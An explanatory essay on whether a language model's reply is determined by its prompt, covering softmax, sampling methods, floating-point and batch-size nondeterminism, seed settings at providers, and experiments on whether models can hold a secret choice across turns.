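# Whether a Language Model's Output Is Determined by Its Input, and What This Means for Controlling It

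## How a language model turns a prompt into a reply

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. When a user enters some text, called the prompt, the program picks a next piece, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

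People disagree about how tightly a prompt constrains the reply, which matters to anyone who hopes to control a model through written instructions. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much replies to the same prompt still vary after engineers turn off random sampling. Some of it arises because writers use the word "determined" differently. Both are easier to follow once we understand a single step of the process.

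### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), a mathematical introduction to the subject, puts the size of the vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The model, a large neural network, then compresses the whole text so far into one list of a few thousand numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for that token, called its logit. This calculation uses billions of numerical settings, called weights, which stay the same from one request to the next once training is over.

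A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion. It takes the exponential of every score, so that all of them become positive, and divides each by the total, so that they add up to one. Most systems also divide the scores beforehand by a number called the temperature, T:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities in the middle row below. The other rows show the same calculation with the logits doubled (temperature 0.5) and halved (temperature 2).

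| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Because of rounding, a row may add up to 0.99 or 1.01.) A low temperature makes the probabilities more uneven and a high one makes them more even, but the order of the tokens never changes. Division by zero is undefined, so "temperature zero" is a name for always taking the most probable token.

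Every step so far is deterministic. Given the text and the weights, the logits are "entirely determined", as Aboulalaâ puts it, and so are the probabilities that softmax computes from them.

### Picking a token

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats this as a special case of a random draw in which a single token has all the probability. In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but on real servers tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.

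However, greedy decoding does not always find the most probable reply. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, points out that greedy decoding can miss a strong continuation that follows a less probable first token. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the best follow-up has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a pair with probability 0.30, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

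The alternative is sampling, which Aboulalaâ explains as throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. At temperature 1, the three toy tokens occupy 0 to 0.67, 0.67 to 0.91, and 0.91 to 1. The dart is a random number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.80, it lands in the second piece, so the second token comes next. The model's only contribution is to set the lengths of the pieces, since the random number contains no information about language.

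Sampling from the full vocabulary sometimes picks an implausible token, because there are thousands of them and their tiny probabilities add up. If they total 3 percent, Aboulalaâ's illustrative figure, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on that mistake. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared machine text with human text and found that always maximising probability gave text that was too probable and too uniform, while unrestricted sampling gave text much less probable than what people write.

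Engineers therefore usually remove the less probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k set to 2, the toy example drops its third token, and the other two get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A fixed k suits some positions and not others, because there is hardly more than one sensible next token after "The capital of France is" but there are many after "The story begins with". Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which the 2019 paper introduced, adapts to this by keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.85 and temperature 1, it keeps the first two toy tokens. At temperature 0.5, the first token reaches 0.85 alone, so the draw at that step has only one possible result even though the system is still sampling.

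Computers usually make these random choices with a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long irregular-looking series. The same seed gives the same series, and if the probabilities are also the same at every step, it gives the same reply. Users cannot always count on the probabilities being the same. In its 2024 documentation, OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against making repeatability the main goal.

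### How an early draw changes the rest

Once the program has picked a token, it attaches it to the text and sends the longer text through the network again. From then on the pick has the same standing as the words the user typed. The probability of a whole reply y, made up of n tokens, after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

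Computing this probability for every possible continuation gives the output distribution. The distribution is too large to list, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of a hundred tokens. Any single text is usually improbable, even the most likely one. If every step had the same probabilities as the toy example at temperature 1, the model would pick the top token ten times in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

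Drawing a different token can change the rest of a reply. "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" begin very different stories, an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested this effect on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that has long since been replaced. For each question, the researchers generated one reply, went through it token by token, swapped in every alternative with at least a 5 percent probability (up to ten of them), and generated 30 continuations from each. One question asked for an actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the reply named Mia Sara and almost all the continuations then named her instead. The researchers found at least one abrupt shift like this in 43 percent of the questions they took from MMLU, a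 multiple-choice exam for models, and in none of their coin-flip puzzles. With only 30 questions per task and one old model, these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the mechanism is the same in any model that feeds the tokens it picks back in as input.

A few of the random draws that choose tokens probably matter far more than the rest. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), only a minority of over a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning had high entropy, meaning that probability was spread over several candidates; at the other positions, the next token was close to certain. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10 percent of the high-entropy tokens helped plan the solution, and many of the others seemed to change only the phrasing or a detail of the calculation. Two replies can therefore diverge at the fifth word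 and still reach the same answer, or match for a paragraph and then give different names.

### Where instructions come in

A language model is first trained to predict text. Post-training comes after this stage and makes the model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A model without post-training may continue with more questions about capitals, while a post-trained model answers that it is Paris.

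Instructions reach the model as tokens, like any other text. Chat software joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into what Lambert describes as "a single flat token sequence", with special tokens marking the source of each part. Instructions have no separate channel in this setup, and when they work, they do so by changing the logits.

### What "follows from the prompt" can mean

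With the machinery in place, the claim that a reply follows from its prompt turns out to have at least three meanings.

A prompt can logically entail a conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, without forcing the model to write it. For example, "All ravens are black and Rex is a raven, so Rex is" entails that Rex is black, but a sampler may well produce "a" on the way to "a black bird", or something false. Most prompts entail no reply, because a question or a request is not a premise.

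A model's reply is causally determined if, given the prompt and the other circumstances, no other reply could have come out. An ideal greedy decoder that completes "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with "eggs" does so every time, even though "butter" is logically possible. Whether a reply is determined depends on which circumstances are included. The prompt alone may allow several replies even when the prompt, weights, settings and random seed together allow only one.

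Statistical dependence is a much weaker condition, which requires only that the probabilities of the replies change with the prompt. For example, "eggs" is more likely after the recipe than after "The capital of France is". Two things can be statistically dependent without one causing the other, as when a falling barometer accompanies storms but does not cause them. A cause also need not determine its effect. Loading a die causes more sixes, but no particular throw has to be a six.

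A second ambiguity is whether the prompt is supposed to determine the output distribution, the exact string, or the meaning. Joshi and colleagues give a standard of stability for each. Distributional reproducibility means that the same outputs occur with the same frequencies over many runs. Bitwise determinism means that every run produces a bit-for-bit identical output. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the task result stays the same across runs and small changes in wording.

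A reply's wording can vary while its meaning stays the same. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. If a model had a hundred ways of saying that the capital is Paris, each with a probability of 1 percent, nobody could predict the string, but the meaning would be certain. Conversely, a system that returns identical bits every time it receives the same prompt may still give a wrong answer when the user rewords the question. So although Joshi and colleagues call semantic stability the weakest of their standards, that ranking holds only for repeats of one prompt.

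There are three competing views of how a prompt relates to a reply. The first is that a reply is a function of its input, so the whole input, including the weights, settings, seed and state of the machine, allows only one reply. The second is that the prompt fixes only a probability distribution, from which each reply is drawn. The third is that the prompt causes the reply, because a different prompt would have changed which replies were likely, but does not determine which of the likely replies appears.

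## The view that the output is a function of the input

In mathematics, a function gives exactly one output for each input. According to the first of the three views, chatbots fit this definition even though the same prompt often produces different replies, because the prompt is only part of the input.

### The argument

In full, the input has five parts:

$$y = f(x, w, s, r, e)$$

Here y is the reply, x the prompt, w the weights, s the decoding settings such as temperature, and r the seed. The numerical environment, e, is the chips, the software and anything else that affects how the computer rounds numbers.

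The argument for this view takes one token at a time. The forward pass (the calculation that leads from the text to the logits) is only arithmetic, so the prompt, weights, settings and numerical environment together determine a single set of probabilities. The seed determines which token is drawn from them. The same reasoning applies to every later token. *CoRun* (2026), which describes a system for getting repeatable replies from a busy server, relies on an inductive argument of this kind.

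Someone might object that the seed is itself random, because software often takes a fresh one for each request. But where a value came from makes no difference to whether the output is a function of it. A calculator computes a function even when a toddler is pressing the keys. (Causal models of a sampler also separate the random noise from the fixed mechanism.)

SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, treats the seed as an input in this way. It uses the seed to compute a noise number for each candidate token, adds that number to the token's logit, and chooses the token with the highest total. The noise is distributed so that each token's chance of being chosen equals its softmax probability. For the toy vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, a seed might give the noise numbers -0.19, 1.50 and 0.37. The totals are then 1.81, 2.50 and 0.37, so SGLang chooses the second token,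 and does so every time it uses that seed with those logits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) states that the same inputs and seed always give the same sample, even at temperatures above zero.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when the company's model, Claude, could use several words equally well, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice, instead of an arbitrary random number generator. The company compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew pi could later work out from the list of moves where they came from. Claude's words likewise look as random to readers as before, but anyone with the key can test whether the words fit it.

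Even on this view, the same prompt may get different replies. The pi game, for example, starts from a randomly chosen digit. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, says the key biases the draw towards certain tokens, so other randomness can still affect the result.

### Why replies vary even at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the seed has no effect and the same prompt should always produce the same reply. Hosted models often produce different replies anyway. Setting a seed does not eliminate the variation either. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when two requests share a seed and a system fingerprint, a code for the state of the provider's system. Longer replies tend to vary more.

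If the view is right, another part of the input must be changing. Horace He identified that part in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab (inference means running a model after its training). The explanation starts with rounding.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. If a computer kept three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 would come to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many digits to store. The order of addition then starts to matter, which it never does in ordinary arithmetic:

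$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that rounding removes the 0.1, and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals, all close to zero. Language models are more prone to these rounding differences than most software because they add thousands of products for each logit and often store numbers in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant decimal digits.

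This explains why a different order would give a different result, but not why the order changes between requests. A popular explanation was that a graphics chip (GPU) does many calculations at once and adds up the results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. He tested this by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and every result matched bit for bit. Some GPU operations do add numbers in the order they arrive, but a language model's forward pass normally uses none of them.

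The same input can produce different outputs because the number of other people using the service varies. A server processes requests in batches for efficiency, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Theaptly small GPU programs that do the calculations, called kernels, divide up the work according to the batch size. In a large batch, there is enough work for each of the chip's cores to compute whole sums alone. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a long sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. A sum of 1,000 numbers might be computed as a single sum on a busy server and as four sums of 250 on a quiet one. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they round at different points, so their results can differ.

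The small differences then carry through the network to the logits. They usually don't change which token is picked, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But suppose two tokens lead the rest with logits of 4.001 and 4.000, and a different order of addition lowers the first to 3.999. Greedy decoding then picks the second token, and the rest of the reply can change too.

He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from Alibaba. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, 992 replies went on to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City".

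Both birthplaces are correct, so counting distinct strings overstates how much the replies disagreed about the birthplace. The split at token 103 also accounts for little of the variety. Only eight replies took the rarer branch, so at least 72 of the 80 versions had "Queens" at that token and diverged later.

He then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The test used one prompt on one model, but it is strong evidence about the cause, because keeping the order of addition constant removed all of the variation.

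Differences between runs can also come from sources other than batch size. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a study of a memory-saving method, ran the same calculation twice in the same process on NVIDIA's GH200 chips, and the results matched bit for bit at only 30 percent of positions. Using the deterministic setting in PyTorch, a standard programming library, did not help. The researchers traced the problem to one attention kernel (attention is the step in which the model combines information from different tokens). When they disabled that kernel, every position matched, even across separate machines of the same type, and the model ran no slower. So He's claim that the forward pass always repeats exactly does not hold for every chip and software version. The exception still fits the wider view, because it too had a specific cause that the researchers could remove.

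### Which tokens can flip

Rounding can only change a choice that was already close. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how close by recording token probabilities instead of only comparing finished texts. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on four kinds of chip, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. Each model answered ten exam questions, in batches with 1 to 15 other questions, and they ran each configuration 50 times. They stopped comparing at the first token where any run diverged, so every probability they compared followed the same text.

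Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved from run to run, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved markedly. The logits themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With only two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends only on d, the gap between their logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

If rounding shifts the gap by a small amount δ, the probability changes by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows how an illustrative shift of 0.1 changes three starting probabilities.

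| Probability before the shift | p(1 − p) | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.525 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.816 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.991 |

For each position, Fu and colleagues looked at the ten most probable tokens. Over the 50 runs, about 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The average variation was small mainly because about 90 percent of the probabilities were below 0.1. A reply of several hundred tokens still has many chances to reach a position where the top tokens are almost equally probable, which fits Microsoft's warning about longer outputs.

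Larger batches increased the variation. The choice of chip or model made little difference. Model size also made little difference in a further test on models with 270 million to 12 billion weights. The study used a single GPU at a time, one number format and English exam questions. Large commercial models run on many GPUs at once, and combining results across chips adds more sums whose order can change.

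Rounding also matters when the system samples with a fixed seed, because it slightly moves the boundaries between the pieces of the line in the dart picture. A dart at 0.80 still lands on the second toy token, but a dart right beside the boundary at 0.67 can end up on either side of it. So a fixed seed repeats the throw but does not guarantee the same token. Image generators have the same problem. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that the seed alone does not determine the picture when the batch varies.

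To see how often a flip happens in ordinary use, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then in changing batches. They generated 512 tokens for each request. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end. But after the first differing token, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching tokens.

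### What repeatable replies cost

A batch-invariant kernel cannot split sums differently for small batches, so it leaves some of the chip idle. In a separate speed test, He ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU and asked for 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens. The normal software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60 percent longer than normal.

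Later the same month, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang based on this idea. It measured an average slowdown of 34 percent with the two faster of the mode's three attention kernels. In one test of 50 trials, normal mode produced 18 different outputs and deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown.

vLLM, another widely used program for running models, has a similar mode. In late 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described it as a beta feature that may reduce speed. Its developers have checked it on dozens of models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. vLLM at first required recent NVIDIA data-centre chips for it, but the mode now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and on some from AMD and Intel. The example in the documentation sets the temperature to 0.7 and the seed to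 42, so the feature is meant for sampling as well as for greedy decoding.

A batch-invariant mode does not always make a model batch-invariant. In a student report, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's mode on several small models, and none of them was batch-invariant on their machines. They had not tested the model for which the developers claimed batch invariance, and the software has changed since.

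Consistent kernels alone do not guarantee the same output for the same prompt. *Vosti* (2026) points out that a server may also cut a long prompt into pieces of varying size, or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Either can change the input that the kernels receive.

Gond and colleagues object that batch invariance slows every request to provide a guarantee that few need. In their test, a batch of eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens a second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes the recent ones with a fixed batch shape. It releases the tokens that match and redoes the rest. This check runs only on requests that require deterministic output, and more than half of the requests never needed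 a correction.

Later systems reduce the slowdown in other ways. *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape, so that ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order, and reports 15 to 324 percent more output per second than batch-invariant software. *Detent* (2026) selects kernels without using information about the batch, and claims close to normal speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built batch-invariant kernels for both training and use "with minimal performance overhead". These are the developers' own figures, measured on different models and workloads, so they do not show which system is fastest. They support the judgement in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem".

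Much of the demand for deterministic output comes from companies that train models. In reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, a model generates replies and learns from their scores. The software that generates the replies often rounds differently from the software that trains the model, so the two in effect run slightly different models. In one of He's experiments, this mismatch made the scores collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs agreed bit for bit, but a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

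### What users of hosted models can set

People who run an open model on their own machines can fix every part of the input. Customers of the large providers have much less control, and in some respects less than they used to.

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in 2023, along with the system fingerprint. In late 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, marked both as deprecated, meaning OpenAI advises against relying on them. OpenAI promises a "best effort" there and adds that "determinism is not guaranteed". A developer who started the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* found no seed setting in OpenAI's newer Responses interface.

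Anthropic has also restricted the decoding settings. According to Anthropic, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that changes temperature, top-p or top-k from its default returns an error, so customers cannot ask for greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that the same settings can cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

Software that makes a model's replies repeatable has become faster and more widely available, but customers of these two companies have fewer ways to request such replies.

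### What counts as the input

The evidence supports the view that the complete input determines the reply. Researchers who held the numerical environment constant got identical replies, and when replies differed, they could usually find out why. But the view is convincing partly because it defines "input" broadly. If every circumstance counts, a coin toss may also be a function of its input, which would include the force of the thumb, the spin and the air in the room. That would not mean that a person who says "heads" controls how the coin lands.

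Nobody can repeat a coin toss exactly, but a computer can store a language model's random seed as a whole number and use it again years later. Batch invariance keeps server load from affecting the reply, and an engineer can set the few inputs that remain. The view is therefore more than the truism that everything has causes.

This view is still of little use to someone who controls only the prompt. He notes that a server returns the same results when given exactly the same set of requests, but that for any one user, other people's requests are "not an 'input' to the system" and are instead part of its unpredictable behaviour. The same is true of a seed that the provider picks and never shows. When these values vary, one prompt can lead to many replies, so the reply is a function of the complete input but not of the prompt alone.

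Defenders of the view can reply that this is the provider's choice rather than a fact about language models. A provider could use batch-invariant software, accept a seed from the user, and return the seed it used if the user did not choose one. A user could then reproduce a reply exactly, and an investigator could replay a disputed one. Gond and colleagues list auditing, evaluation and software testing among the tasks that need determinism.

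This reply works only if the provider also keeps the rest of the system unchanged. He notes that a different GPU or version of PyTorch may give a different result. In its now-archived instructions for the seed setting, OpenAI said it expected to update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. A saved seed is useless if the provider has since replaced the weights or the software. A dependable replay service would have to keep old versions running, which adds to the cost of using slower kernels.

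With full access to the seed, users could find a good reply once and get it back, provided that the prompt, the seed and the system all stay the same. They would still have to run the model to learn what the reply is, and a small change to the prompt could produce a different one. Repeatable replies do not necessarily follow instructions any better, and some researchers argue against deterministic inference altogether.

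## The view that the prompt fixes only a distribution

Users of a chatbot usually know neither the seed nor the server load, so supporters of the second view set both aside. They argue that, if the weights and decoding settings stay the same, the prompt determines the probability of each possible reply, and the actual reply is drawn at random according to those probabilities.

This view is compatible with the first. A shuffled deck of cards has a definite order, but a player who can't see the order still has to think in probabilities. The two views differ on which description is more useful to someone who can change only the prompt. If the second description is more useful, a command can make obedience very likely but usually leaves some chance of disobedience.

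### A tree of continuations

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, pictured the possible replies of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as a tree. The prompt is the trunk. Each token the sampler could draw next starts a branch, which splits again at the following token. A single reply is one path from the trunk to the end of a branch. They built a writing tool that displays many of these paths, so that an author can go back to a fork and try a different branch.

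Where only one next token makes sense, GPT-3 often gave it a probability above 0.99, so extra branches there would mostly be nonsense. One method that Reynolds and McDonell describe therefore draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, like the one used in top-p sampling. With a threshold of 0.9, a position where one token has probability 0.99 would normally get one branch, and a position with five equally likely tokens would get five.

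Reynolds and McDonell also distinguish two reasons why one prompt has many continuations. Suppose a user types "Write a birthday message for Sam." Sam could be a small child or the user's boss. They call this interpretational multiplicity, which means that the text is compatible with more than one present situation. Even if Sam is known to be the boss, thousands of messages would be suitable. This is dynamic multiplicity, which means that one situation can continue in many ways.

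More detail in the prompt mainly reduces interpretational multiplicity. Adding that Sam is the boss and is turning fifty rules out the cartoon dinosaurs, but the wording still depends on sampling. Less random decoding settings reduce variation in both interpretation and wording, but the output may still rest on a wrong assumption about who Sam is.

The boundary between the two multiplicities is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on how much counts as part of the situation. If the situation includes the sender's love of puns, then a pun resolves uncertainty about the present. If it doesn't, the pun is just one way the situation could continue. The network computes only next-token probabilities, so the two multiplicities are categories for people to use and don't correspond to separate parts of the program.

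### Characters that the prompt leaves open

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to the characters that chatbots seem to have. They describe a language model with its sampler as a simulator and each character it can produce as a simulacrum, a picture they credit to the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022). The simulator is like a weather program, which can compute a storm or a calm day, depending on the starting conditions, but is neither of them. In this picture, the prompt supplies the starting conditions and sampling generates what follows.

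A prompt rarely contains enough information to single out one character for the model to play. A polite greeting could be the first line of a helpful assistant, a con artist or a butler in a murder mystery. Shanahan and colleagues say that these characters exist "in superposition", meaning that there is a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. Each new sentence makes some of them less likely. They compare the chatbot to an improvising actor who discovers the character while playing it.

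Their paper is about base models, which have had no post-training, but nearly everyone who uses a chatbot today uses a post-trained model.

### The game of twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the lack of a fixed character with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start and remembers it while the other player tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When a user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, the conversation contains no object, so each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that message, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which would not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

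Nobody could notice this from playing the game normally. Suppose the only possible objects are a lamp, a cup, a car and a ship, all equally likely, and the player is asked whether the object is small. A player who chose at the start says yes half the time, because two of the four objects are small. A player who improvises can also say yes half the time, then pick at random, with equal chance, between the two objects that fit the answer. Over many games, both players name each object a quarter of the time. They differ only when someone rewinds a game. If it is rewound to just after a yes, the first player names the same object on every replay, while the second switches between the lamp and the cup.

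Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a classroom version of the game with a rewind button. In his example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the object was man-made, then answered yes to "Is it relatively small?", and the game ended with a lamp. When the user went back and repeated the question about size, 14 answers were yes and 2 were no. The user continued from one of the "no" answers, and that game ended with a car. This is one example with 16 draws. The user also asked different questions in the second game, so the changed answer alone doesn't explain the car. But the example does show that no object was fixed when the model answered the question about size.

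*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 17 models that needs no rewinding. The researchers ask a model to think of a number, say from 1 to 10, and then ask in separate runs whether it is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model fixed one number each time, the probabilities of a yes would add up to 1. But each number is wrong nine times out of ten, so a model that favours the more probable answer will say no to all of them, and the total will be close to 0. Greedy decoding is especially prone to this because it turns a 90 percent chance of no into a certainty.

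But a total of 1 would not prove that the model had fixed a number. A model that had not fixed one would also get a total of 1 if it answered yes to each number with probability 0.1. The test can therefore detect a poor imitation of a player with a secret number, but not a perfect one.

### What happens when the choice is in the text

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, so the runs could not contain different secret choices. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten.

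In a second version, the text included the choice, for example "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave about 99.9 percent of the probability to the right option. In a third version, Shkolnikov let the sampler pick an option and added the pick to the conversation. Later answers agreed with it in about 99 percent of the branches. So the models could reliably keep to a choice once it was in their input.

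Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested longer games. In Hangman, the model is supposed to choose a secret word while the other player guesses letters. In a second game, the model plays a patient with a secret illness, and a medical student asks about symptoms. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal the secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the other candidates.

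The models were from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and all of them write out private reasoning before they answer. Chat software often deletes this reasoning after each turn. For each model, the researchers ran 50 games with the reasoning deleted and 50 with it kept. The table gives the percentage of games that passed.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Patient, reasoning deleted | Patient, reasoning kept |
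|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

Qwen3 32B may have scored low as a patient for a separate reason. It often revealed the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure.

Deleting a model's reasoning can lead it to change a word it had already chosen, as an example from Google's Gemini 3 shows. According to the summary of its reasoning in the first turn, the model chose the word "GALAXY". The user then asked whether the word contained an A. The next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

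Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a chatbot with access only to the visible conversation can't both keep a secret and answer consistently with it. Suppose the secret word is either "cat" or "dog" and the player guesses the letter A. The correct reply is yes for "cat" and no for "dog". But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the chatbot has the same probability of saying yes in both, and that probability can't be both 1 and 0.

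This proof assumes that the same conversation could occur with either secret word. It doesn't apply to a chatbot that always chooses "cat" after the same opening message, because that chatbot could work out its secret again at every turn. But without some private record, a chatbot can't choose its secret at random and then stick to it.

All of this supports Shanahan and colleagues' central point that whatever the text leaves open stays open until the sampler draws it. It also supports the qualification in their footnote that a hidden monologue recording the object would easily solve the problem. Asking a model to "decide now and tell me later" may therefore not work unless the software stores the decision. The memory that Baldelli and colleagues built for this purpose usually took fewer than 100 tokens.

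### The prompt as evidence about its source

If a model predicts how a text will continue, then it helps to know what kind of text it is. A prompt can be treated as evidence about this, much as a torn page is evidence about the book it came from. The usual way to write this down is a mixture, which is a weighted average over the possible sources s of the text:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x)\, p(y \mid s, x)$$

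$$p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(s)\, p(x \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\, p(x \mid s')}$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the continuation. In the first line, p(y | s, x) is the probability that source s would continue the prompt with y, and p(s | x) is the weight of that source. The second line uses Bayes' rule to compute the weight from the prior p(s), which is how common the source is before anyone sees the prompt, and the likelihood p(x | s), which is how probable the prompt would be if it came from that source.

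The formula can also represent the two multiplicities. If the sources stand for different situations, uncertainty about s is interpretational multiplicity, and the variety among the continuations from one source is dynamic multiplicity.

Consider a command with two possible sources. One is a conversation with a cooperative assistant, which has a weight of 0.9 once the command is there and follows orders with probability 0.98. The other is a story in which characters ignore orders. It has a weight of 0.1, and the character complies with probability 0.2. The overall probability that the command works is

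$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.902$$

Suppose the sampler draws a sentence of refusal, which has probability 0.02 under the cooperative source and 0.8 under the story. The sentence becomes part of the text, so it changes the weights. The cooperative source now has 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and the story has 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which become about 0.18 and 0.82 when we divide each by their total. If the user gives another order, the probability of compliance is now only about 0.34. The table also shows the case where the first sentence complies.

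| Text so far | Weight of the cooperative source | Probability that the next order works |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The command and a sentence that complies | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The command and a sentence of refusal | 0.18 | 0.34 |

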